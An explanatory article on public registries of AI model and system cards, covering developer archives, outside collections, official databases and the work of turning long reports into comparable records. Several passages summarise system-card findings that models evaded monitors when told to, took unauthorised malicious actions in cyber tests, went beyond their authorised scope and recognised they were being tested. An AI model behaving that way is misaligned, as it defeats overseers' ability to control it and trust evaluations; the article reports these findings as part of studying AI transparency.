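# Searchable Public Registries of AI Model and System Reports

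## What are model reports, and what does a registry of them add?

AI companies publish documents about many of the models they release, explaining what a model is for, how it scored in tests, what harm it could do and what the company has done to prevent that harm. "Model report" is the umbrella term for these documents, which developers call model cards, system cards, risk reports and other names. A registry is any public, searchable collection of model reports or of facts taken from them. Some developers keep a list of their own reports, while outside groups gather reports from many developers. Each entry in a registry, called a record, may cover a single report, a model or a whole company.

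The reports are already public, so it is not obvious what a registry adds. That depends on what the reports contain and how much work it takes to act on them.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card when machine-learning models came with little or no documentation and researchers tended to discover faults only after a model was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The paper's nine authors, eight of them with Google addresses, presented the proposal at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019.

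"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that developers attach a one-to-two-page record to each trained model they released. The record would have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or the conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important part was the test results, which developers would report separately for each relevant group and for combinations of traits, such as age and sex, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people.

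When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, they expected that once the cards became standard, people choosing a model could compare several side by side. But they also let developers tailor the sections to each case and did not ask them to reveal proprietary training techniques. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that developers often cited the 2019 proposal as their template, but that their documents varied so much in breadth and depth that it made meaningful comparison difficult.

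### System cards

A model usually reaches the public as part of a product, alongside other models, filters and human reviewers. The same image classifier can serve one system that flags harmful content and another that recommends posts. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, therefore proposed documenting the whole system in what it called a system card. Meta published a prototype the next day, covering how Instagram ranks its feed, and introduced it in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). Meta acknowledged that a card goes out of date as the system changes, a problem every registry since has shared, and suggested adding time stamps.

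OpenAI used the same name for documents that describe the dangers of its systems, whereas Meta had wanted to show ordinary users how a product works. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier card for DALL·E 2, an image generator that the company began previewing in April 2022, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The better-known example is the long system card that OpenAI (2023) attached to its technical report on the language model GPT-4 in March 2023.

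The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from law to nuclear risk, to probe the model for harmful behaviour. It compares an early version of the model with the launched one to show what the safety work changed, and describes measures outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. A system card in this sense is a document on a deployed system that covers the model, its safeguards, the tests of its risks and often the reasons for releasing it.

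The terms "model card" and "system card" are still used loosely. Anthropic's website lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards". The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card" on one page, but an entry from four days later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". A search by document type alone will therefore miss some of these documents.

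### Safety frameworks

Many system cards are hard to understand without the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework sets capability thresholds for all of a company's models, and a system card reports where one model stands against them.

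OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is an example. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version of GPT-5 could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution, which activated the safeguards the framework attaches to that level. Readers can learn about this decision from the system card alone, but they also need the version of the framework that applied at the time to judge whether the decision followed it.

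### What a system card of 2026 contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, accompanied what the company called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The card opens with a change log, which had six entries by the end of September. These include a correction to health scores that OpenAI had computed with a misconfigured test, and new appendices on two more models and on a line of agents built on Astra.

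A seven-point safety overview follows. The first point is that Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. Most of the other points describe improvements over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in one, OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought, had become less useful for catching misbehaviour and that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

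The 2019 template gives training data its own section, but OpenAI covers it in one sentence, stating that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them. OpenAI writes more about its own use of the model before release, which the framework also covers. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and arranged for alerts to reach people who could stop it.

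The tests come next and take up most of the document. OpenAI measured how Astra responds to harmful requests and to users under 18, how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals), how often it makes factual errors, and whether it respects restrictions that hinder a task. In one of the larger tests, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and automated monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers also contributed, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

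OpenAI warns in a system card that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. This matters for any attempt to catalogue the scores. The cards have also become much longer than Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary on the technology website All Things How, Anthropic's April 2026 document is 232 pages long.

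### Archives, structured indexes and scorecards

Registries differ in how much they process this material before readers see it. A reader might want to know whether a developer tested for biological misuse, and how.

An archive stores model reports or links to them, so readers have to find the answer to a question in the reports themselves. For Claude Opus 4, the reader would open Anthropic's *System card* (2025) and turn to section 7.2, which covers trials of how much the model helps people trying to acquire biological weapons, probing by experts, virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards under its policy, and it released the model with those safeguards. The reader gets all the detail Anthropic published, but has to repeat the search for every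 other developer.

A structured index breaks the documents into fields. Someone reads each card and enters, for example, "biological misuse tested: yes", perhaps with a second field for the method. The reader can then compare fifty models in a minute, but loses detail. GPT-4 would probably get a "yes", since OpenAI's outside experts included specialists in biological risk. Their work was open-ended probing, which OpenAI itself said was not a comprehensive evaluation, but a yes/no field would not distinguish it from Anthropic's series of tests.

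A scorecard adds a judgement to the fields, such as points, grades or ranks. Its compiler might give full marks for trials with human participants, half marks for a set of exam questions and no marks for a report that describes no testing. Readers can see the verdict quickly, but it reflects the compiler's opinion of what good testing is. One website can do all three jobs, and if its scorecard links each grade to a field and each field to a page, sceptical readers can trace a grade back to its source.

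### From publication to consequence

People who build or praise registries often speak of accountability. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers. The actor may face good or bad consequences as a result.

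The forum can be a parliament, a court or a journalist. The obligation can be informal, and the consequences can be as mild as bad publicity. For Bovens, though, consequences must be possible, or the actor is only providing information. He says explicitly that transparency alone is not enough, since openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what is disclosed.

A developer that posts a system card on its website has therefore done the first part of what Bovens describes, and only if some obligation lay behind it, whether from law or from the company's own promises. In his typical cases the forum then has the account in hand, because a minister reports to a parliament. Most model reports go to nobody in particular, which makes finding them a step of its own. That gives four steps:

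1. A developer publishes a report.
2. Someone finds it and compares it with others, or with what the developer promised.
3. Someone with standing to ask questions judges the developer's conduct.
4. A consequence follows.

A registry directly supplies only the second step. Its compilers can show that a report is missing, but they cannot write it or make a developer answer questions. A scorecard partly supplies the third step, since a grade is a judgement, but the developer doesn't have to reply to its compiler. Consequences require someone with leverage, such as a regulator, a large customer or a newspaper. Bovens describes a similar division of labour in government, where ombudsmen and many audit offices expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

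### The case for registries, and the basic doubt

The second step is still valuable, because it takes a lot of work without help. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards, far more than anyone could read. Frontier developers publish fewer but longer documents, and spread the facts across several of them. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to a separate Risk Report, published the month before, for the reasons. A registry that holds both documents saves each reader from having to search for them. The NTIA suggested that federal agencies could make AI disclosures easier to access, following the precedent of EDGAR, the US securities regulator's database of company filings, and FAERS, the drug regulator's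 database of side-effect reports.

Comparing reports also reveals omissions that a reader of only one would miss. Meta broke down the training data for its language model LLaMA by source, with 67% from a filtered crawl of the web and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Someone who reads only the LLaMA 2 card may assume this is normal practice and not realize that Meta had given more detail before.

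The third benefit is a lasting record. In February 2026, Anthropic changed a commitment in its Opus 4.6 card from covering "all future models" to covering "all future frontier models" above a certain capability. Anthropic said the new wording accurately mirrored the commitment in its Opus 4.5 card. That may well be true, but checking it requires copies of the Opus 4.5 card and of the Opus 4.6 card from before the edit.

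However, a registry has the same limitations as the reports it copies, which developers write themselves. Within the limits of the law, developers choose most of the tests, which results go into the summary, and what to leave out. The NTIA pointed out that when each company discloses in its own way, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is obscuring information or doesn't have it.

The Astra card is a fair test, because OpenAI was open about several unwelcome findings. In the overview, OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Much further down, the card gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled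 it out. The two findings are compatible, since the first only compares Astra with an older model, but a compiler who works from the overview will record the first and miss the second. Apollo Research tested a near-final version for three days. Because Astra so often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In a structured index, a field for external testing would show "yes" for Astra but not what either group found.

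## Which registries exist, and what does each one catalogue?

The big developers each keep an archive of their own reports, so anyone looking for the Astra card will probably start on OpenAI's website. Outside groups run collections that cover several developers, and official bodies have set up or proposed a few more. Ranking these registries by size makes little sense because a record can cover anything from a single test score to a whole company.

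### Developers' own archives

OpenAI posts its system cards on its *Deployment safety* site. The company says the site is meant to share how deployed models perform in evaluations, which risks it measures and what it does to improve. Each record is a document, and on 24 November 2026 the eight latest included system cards for an image generator and a model called GPT-6 Cyber, as well as a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

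OpenAI gives no total, and counting the entries would not show how many models it has documented. Four of those eight were addenda or updates to earlier material. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, in an addendum to the Astra card, so a count of system cards alone would miss it. Counting every entry would include GPT-6 Luna at least twice, because it has an addendum and shares an October update with GPT-6 Sol.

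Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is a plainer list that gives a name, date and link in each row. As of November 2026, the most recent date was 5 November, when Google updated the card for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Here too, a row does not always represent one model, since one card covers four audio products in the Gemini 3.8 family.

The date column is headed "Published or updated date", so each row shows only one of the two. Gemini 4 Argon appears as "Updated 13 October 2026", and the list doesn't show when Google first published that card or what it changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that cards may be updated from time to time, for instance to add new evaluations, and refers readers to the company's website for a "comprehensive list", which can only mean a list of Google's own cards.

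Anthropic (2026) condenses its system cards into summary tables on its Transparency Hub. Each Claude model has the same headings: description, benchmarked capabilities, acceptable uses, release date, modalities (whether the model handles text, images or speech), training method, training data, and testing methods and results. The hub also links to each full system card. It is therefore a small structured index as well as an archive, but it covers only Anthropic's models.

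The entries share headings, but their contents are only partly comparable. Under "Benchmarked Capabilities", Anthropic's entries for its three newest models as of late November, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, only refer readers to section 8 of each system card. Under "Testing Methods and Results", Anthropic summarises a different selection of safety results for each model. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, the one for Haiku 5.5 covers election questions and the safety of agents, and the one for Opus 5.5 starts with how the model handles conversations about eating disorders. Readers who want to compare all three on elections have to consult the system cards.

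The detail Anthropic gives varies even where it covers the same topics. For both Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it summarises the tests that its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for under three topics: misaligned behaviour, AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On its index of overall capability, it reports a score of 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5, against 169.12 for Opus 5.5, but says only that Haiku 5.5 scored "well below" Opus 5.5.

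A company's archive is also of little use for comparing the company with its rivals. The reports do contain some comparisons, such as a chart in the Haiku 5.5 entry showing how well Claude models and some competitors resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. But Anthropic chose which test to include, and the chart has no results for three competing models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Haiku 5.5 was most vulnerable on those tasks. There may be a good technical reason for the gap, but a reader can't fill it from Anthropic's site, because Anthropic does not host DeepSeek's documents.

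A bigger problem is that when a developer releases a model without publishing a card for it, the archive has no row for that model. To notice the omission, a reader needs a separate list of the models the company has released or the reports it has promised. Companies have little reason to publish such a list next to their archive, so outsiders have to compile it.

### Free Systems' trading cards

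Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), who write the newsletter Free Systems, asked in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* whether the most useful parts of a release's documentation would fit on something the size of a Pokémon card. For the launch on 10 September 2026, they gathered 22 model and system cards, totalling about 476,000 words, along with release pages and evaluation reports. Reading the cards alone would take about 32 hours at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest.

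Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a free website with one record per model. On 30 November 2026 it had 28 cards from nine developers. OpenAI had nine, Anthropic seven and Meta three, while Google DeepMind, Mistral and Thinking Machines had two each, and xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek one each. Visitors can filter the cards by developer, draw one at random or compare two models.

Astra's condensed card gives the release month, a word count of 28,000, three labels for the model's strengths (reasoning, mathematics and agentic work), some headline benchmark scores and a single capability score of 99. According to a short text on the card, Astra completes scientific workflows but still leaves a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes. The capability score means the site partly rates models as well as cataloguing them, since someone had to decide which abilities count towards the score.

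This is the most convenient of the registries for comparing frontier developers, and one of the few places where a reader can compare a Chinese model with an American one without opening two company websites. But 16 of its 28 cards come from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also a snapshot from its launch. The five models it dates to September 2026 are the same five that Campsie and colleagues' launch post lists as the previous week's releases. By the end of November, Anthropic had published system cards for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Google had published one for Gemini 4 Argon, but none of these models had a trading card. The website calls the set a "First Edition" and has a waiting list for a printed deck, so its makers may plan to release occasional new editions instead of adding each model as it appears.

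### The Evaluation Cards corpus

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry on a different scale. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, runs it as a public website. In early June 2026 it held 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. Each record is a single score, and the average model has about 17 or 18.

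The coalition collected all this by combining three existing kinds of source rather than reading reports one at a time. The scores come from Every Eval Ever, a sister project to which anyone can contribute results in a standard format. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to draft them from papers and code repositories. Facts about the models, such as release date and number of parameters, come from two public catalogues. One of these includes proprietary models, so the corpus covers frontier models too.

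Each score comes with a path that specifies what it measures. In one example from the paper, GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known family of mathematics tests. The path in the corpus identifies this score as accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only "MATH: 0.994" in a table might compare it with another model's score on a different set of problems.

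*Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition's public website, has separate views for a single model, a single benchmark and the whole corpus, with one mode for researchers and another for policymakers. Under its published rules, the coalition never estimates a missing score, and it shows undisclosed fields as blanks. When a developer and an outside tester have both reported on the same model and benchmark, it keeps both results side by side and marks who produced each. Readers can report an error from any record, and the coalition keeps versions of its corrections.

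These rules are good, but there are often few results to apply them to. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so displaying results side by side helps only with the remaining 1.8%.

The corpus also omits most of a system card's content. It can record Astra's score on a mathematics test, but not OpenAI's decision to treat the model as Critical for cybersecurity or the measures that protect saved copies of the model. Someone checking whether a developer behaved responsibly will need the report itself, and the corpus is most useful for checking the numbers in it.

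### Hugging Face

The coalition invites developers to copy their scores to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so that the results appear on the model's page, which already serves as its model card. Hugging Face probably holds more model cards than any other archive, and *What's documented in AI?* analysed 32,000 of them.

Whoever uploads a model writes its card, which can be anything from a detailed report to a few lines. The search function relies on labels that uploaders mostly supply themselves, such as the task, language and licence. It works well for finding a small French speech model with a permissive licence, but is much less useful for finding out which developers tested for biological misuse, since there is no standard label for that.

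Hugging Face also hosts model files, which limits the frontier models it covers. Companies that release their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can upload them there with a card. Astra and the Claude models are closed, so their cards stay on the developers' websites. The platform's main strength is its coverage of smaller models, which are too numerous for any hand-made registry to include.

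### METR's list of safety frameworks

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, maintains *Published company policies*, a public list of the safety frameworks behind the reports. Each entry has a version number, a date and a link. METR says that listing a document is not an endorsement and that it hopes to enable "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

The older versions are the most useful part of METR's list, because frameworks change often and readers have to judge each system card by the framework of its time. On 19 November 2026 the list had nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 of September 2023 to version 3.4. Five dated from 2026, including two from April. A reader of the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic published that same month, could easily pick the wrong version.

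METR has also had a list of who was expected to publish, which developers' archives lack. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. An earlier version of METR's registry, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, archived in November 2025, linked to frameworks from eleven of these companies and named seven that had not yet published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It also noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's document was about AI on devices. METR could account for all twenty companies because the agreement came with a list of signatories. No comparable list exists of all the models that ought to have a system card.

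The next month, the count rose to twelve when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) added NVIDIA. METR broke the frameworks into nine elements and recorded which companies included each, with excerpts so that readers could check. For example, all twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only eight set out conditions for halting a model's development. This turned METR's archive into a structured index of policies, but readers still have to look elsewhere to see whether a company followed its policy for a given model.

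Several other independent registries have a narrower scope or include ratings. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rate companies, the AI Agent Index documents agents, and the Midas Project tracks changes in company policies.

### Official registries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes reports that companies submit voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 countries. Each record covers one company at a given date and contains its answers to a fixed set of questions. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD made public on 15 April 2025, covers how the company defines risks, tests models, protects privacy and secures its systems, among other topics.

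Set questions make companies easier to compare when the questions are very simple. For example, OpenAI answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. Most of its other answers are several paragraphs about the company's general practice. When it discusses particular models, it often refers the reader to its system cards. It mentions that more than 100 outside testers probed GPT-4o before launch, then links to that model's card for the details. The report is a reasonable introduction to how OpenAI says it works, but it is of little use for finding out what the company did with a specific model.

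Reports of this kind can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on the day the OECD published OpenAI's answers, according to a copy of METR's list from March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. OpenAI told the OECD that it evaluates "model autonomy" risks as its framework describes, but METR lists version 2's threat models as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI seems to have written that answer with the older version in mind. The OECD's site now has a banner for a pilot of a second version of the reporting framework, and the OECD invites companies to submit new reports.

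The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, mostly those with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. Providers will have to register these systems before putting them on the market. Much of the database will be public, but entries in areas such as policing and border control will go in a restricted section. Each entry covers a system with a particular use, so a general-purpose model like Astra would not have one, though a recruitment tool built on it might.

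*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Registration is one of those duties, so the database will probably hold little before the end of 2027.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that each national government keep a database of the most capable frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The threshold for inclusion would be set above the models already in use in September 2024, so the first entries would come from the generation after those.

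Developers omit many of the proposed fields from their public reports or cover them only briefly. These fields include the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, the amount, type and origin of the training data, the hardware, and the security around key components. OpenAI's single sentence on Astra's training data would hardly be enough. The proposal has no licensing requirement, so a government could not refuse a model based on its entry. The government would enforce registration by fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover and by requiring businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered.

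The main purpose is to inform governments, which McKernon and colleagues argue have to rely on whatever information developers volunteer. They compare AI with industries where registration is routine. Chemical suppliers in the EU, for instance, must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Even ordinary company registration identifies someone who can receive a lawsuit on the company's behalf. In Bovens's terms, a registry like this would give the account directly to a forum with the power to act on it.

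The proposed registry would be "pragmatically confidential and secure", so journalists and researchers might see only part of it. This limit is probably unavoidable, since developers would not willingly describe their architecture and security to rivals. A national registry would therefore not replace the public ones. A regulator could learn more from it than from any system card, but outsiders could not easily check the regulator's conclusions.

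The table sets out what each registry holds. All those that exist are open to the public.

| Registry | One record is | Size | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Deployment safety | a document | no total given | OpenAI's only |
| Anthropic: Transparency Hub | a model | one table per listed model | Anthropic's only |
| Google DeepMind: Model cards | a card, sometimes for several models | no total given | Google's only |
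| Free Systems: Model Cards | a model | 28 (November 2026) | yes, from nine developers |
| EvalEval Coalition: Evaluation Cards | a test score | 101,955 (June 2026) | yes, among many others |
| Hugging Face | an uploaded model | at least tens of thousands of cards | only those with released weights |
| METR: Published company policies | a safety framework | 12 companies (December 2025) | through their developers' policies |
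| OECD: Hiroshima reports | a company's answers | one report per submission | through their developers' practices |
| EU database (planned) | a high-risk system | not yet in force | only if part of such a system |
| National registries (proposed) | a frontier model | none | yes, but partly confidential |

### Who keeps a registry going

A registry of a fast-moving industry needs constant work, and some of the best-known ones have depended on very few people. The clearest case is AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024 to score what frontier companies were doing to prevent extreme risks. It gave each company percentages in categories such as deployment, security and internal governance, and it had reference pages on subjects like the commitments each company had made. Stein-Perlman had no funding or organisation behind him, and a friend did most of the web development. At the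 launch he asked for help finding the project an institutional home and said the response would decide whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it.

Even favourable feedback added work, as early readers asked for downloadable data, more categories and adjustable scoring weights. Some argued that the criteria unfairly penalised companies for releasing model weights, and Stein-Perlman accepted that part of the scoring was flawed. The companies also kept releasing models and rewriting their policies, and any of these changes could make a grade outdated.

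*AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), one of the project's last publications, summarizes where the companies stood on AI legislation, drawing on one of the site's reference pages. It records, for example, that Anthropic supported California's transparency bill SB 53 and OpenAI opposed it. The site has not been maintained since September 2025. On his forum profile, Stein-Perlman now lists AI Lab Watch as previous work and says he is researching donation opportunities. His posts from October and December 2025 are about political donations and taxes.

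A scorecard can mislead readers if nobody updates it, because a grade from 2024 looks like a judgment of the company today unless it is prominently dated, and a search engine may keep showing it for years. Neglect does less harm to an archive, since its copy of a 2024 system card is still an accurate record of what the company published that year.

Free Systems has three named authors and readers who pay for it, which makes it a little more secure, but its updates still depend on a small team with other things to write. The EvalEval Coalition spreads the work much more widely. Its paper has dozens of authors, software collects much of the data, and developers and researchers can add results themselves. But it depends on the projects that supply its data. If contributors stop sending scores to Every Eval Ever, the corpus will stop growing, even if the coalition maintains its own website well.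 Developers have the money and staff to keep their archives current, but they can stop whenever they like unless a law or a promise obliges them to publish.

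## How is a long report turned into a record that can be compared?

Much of the work of maintaining a structured index is reading new reports and entering them. The compiler has to find the document, store a dated copy, split it into sections, match those sections to a fixed set of fields, enter a value and a page number for each field, check the values, and publish the record with a way for readers to correct it. Software can do a lot of this, and some compilers leave nearly all of it to language models. But mistakes can enter at every step, and someone who sees only the finished table can't tell where.

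### Finding and storing the document

A registry's compilers can miss a report because developers publish information in many places. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) lists white papers, GitHub pages, Hugging Face model cards, system cards and blog posts among these places. A compiler who searches only for system cards might enter "no report" for a developer that described its tests in a blog post, and readers would then blame the developer for the compiler's mistake.

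After finding the document, the compiler needs to save a copy with the date of retrieval, not just a link, because the text may change, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card did. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its Astra card six days after publishing the card. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model and expanded on the limits of the work, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Any record filled in before the revision was based on the earlier text, and readers can check it only if the compiler saved that version.

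### From sections to fields

One document may need several records. OpenAI had released a joint system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 21 November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. A compiler who makes a single record for the card, or copies all its ratings to both models, will misstate Sol's rating for AI self-improvement. Splitting a document can also separate results from their caveats. A compiler working section by section can easily omit a warning that applies to the whole card, such as OpenAI's advice not to compare its safety scores with earlier ones.

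Matching sections to fields is difficult because developers use different names for the same kind of section. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5). They found 947 different section names, then used fuzzy matching, which groups labels that are similar but not identical, to count the names for each topic. Usage information appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and even licences, which are among the most standard parts of documentation, under eight.

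A program that looks for one exact heading will miss most of the relevant sections. Looser matching finds more of them but can combine sections that have little to do with each other. For example, a "Usage" section might contain a few lines of code for running a model or a statement of the purposes the model is suitable for. Only the statement belongs in a field for intended use, so someone has to read the text under the heading to tell which it is.

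The compiler also has to decide how many fields to include. With very few, different practices look the same, as with the earlier yes/no field for biological testing. Most fields would be empty for most models if there were hundreds. Mamirov and colleagues recommend a core of 20 to 30 fields that every high-impact model should report, and want developers to publish them in a machine-readable format alongside the usual PDF or web page. This would remove much of the guesswork, but developers would first have to agree on the fields.

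### Extracting and checking values

A value is useful only if the record also states the conditions under which it holds. *GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI published at the model's launch, reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If a compiler enters "48%" under "out-of-scope behaviour" without mentioning the missing safeguards, the record will appear to describe the product that customers used. The sentence that gives the two figures also doesn't specify whether Astra had its safeguards on, so a careful compiler would check the system card before comparing them.

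Each value in the record should come with a page number and preferably the original wording. Under its published rules, the EvalEval Coalition, which runs Evaluation Cards, links every score to a specific document with a line reference.

The usual way to check values is to have two people fill in the same fields separately and compare the results. For the literature review behind Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues had two reviewers separately sort 730 recommendations from earlier papers on how to report AI tests. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For categories that allowed only one label, kappa was between 0.865 and 0.895, which is high. Reviewers may agree because they share a misunderstanding, but low agreement would have shown that the categories were too vague to use.

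Some errors will survive, so the published record needs a correction process. Reuel and colleagues ask anyone who reports a wrong or missing number to include a source, so that developers can't get a result changed merely because they dislike it. Developers still have little reason to report errors in their favour, so corrections will probably raise scores more often than they lower them. A compiler can offset this bias by rechecking a random sample of all records.

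### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues automated nearly all of these steps in a December 2025 project that scores how completely developers document their models. They took their categories from existing documentation, the EU AI Act's list of required technical documentation, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-based rating of how much developers disclose. They set their own weights, which add up to 100.

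| Section | Weight | Fields worth the most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception (4 each) |
| Critical risk | 20 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; cyber risk (5 each) |
| Model data | 15 | training dataset (7) |
| Model details | 15 | architecture (4) |
| Intended use | 10 | primary intended uses (5) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | inputs, outputs, token count (2 each) |
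| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | hardware, software (2 each) |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | a single field (4) |

Mamirov and colleagues gave the most weight to safety because they wanted to expose gaps that an unweighted count would hide. Some of the individual weights are still hard to justify. For example, a developer earns one point for naming the organisation that built the model, and the same for reporting the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The size of the framework is also unclear, because the text repeatedly refers to 23 subsections but the published table of weights lists 36.

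For each field, the software writes search queries and sends them to Perplexity, a search service, which returns passages from public documents. Three language models read the passages separately, and each chooses a label: "Detailed" for specific and substantive information, "Mentioned" for something vague, or "Absent" for nothing relevant. The majority label determines the field's score, and the software adds up the weighted scores. Mamirov and colleagues do not say how many points "Mentioned" earns or what happens if the three models choose three different labels.

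The exercise covered 50 models and cost less than $3. Three models judged every field, which makes 3,450 judgements if there are 23 fields and 5,400 if there are 36, at less than a tenth of a cent each. A person spending only five minutes on each field for each model would need about 96 hours to cover 23 fields. This strongly favours automation, particularly when developers update their documents every few weeks.

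Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points for deception (148 in total), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these fields is worth four points, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each, and they lost about three quarters of that for deception. The totals are less useful for comparing fields with different weights. Red teaming, for example, is worth one point, so the models could lose at most 50 points on it.

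In their separate analysis of the 100 Hugging Face cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that more than 90% included the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, though often superficially. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, which is how far people can understand why a model produces its outputs.

It's hard to know how far to trust the scores for the 50 models. Mamirov and colleagues write that they validated the pipeline by running it on many kinds of model, including open, closed and vision models. They report no comparison with human raters, so nobody knows how often a label is wrong. Having three models vote helps if one of them misreads a passage, but not if the search misses the right page, because all three see the same results and will all vote "Absent".

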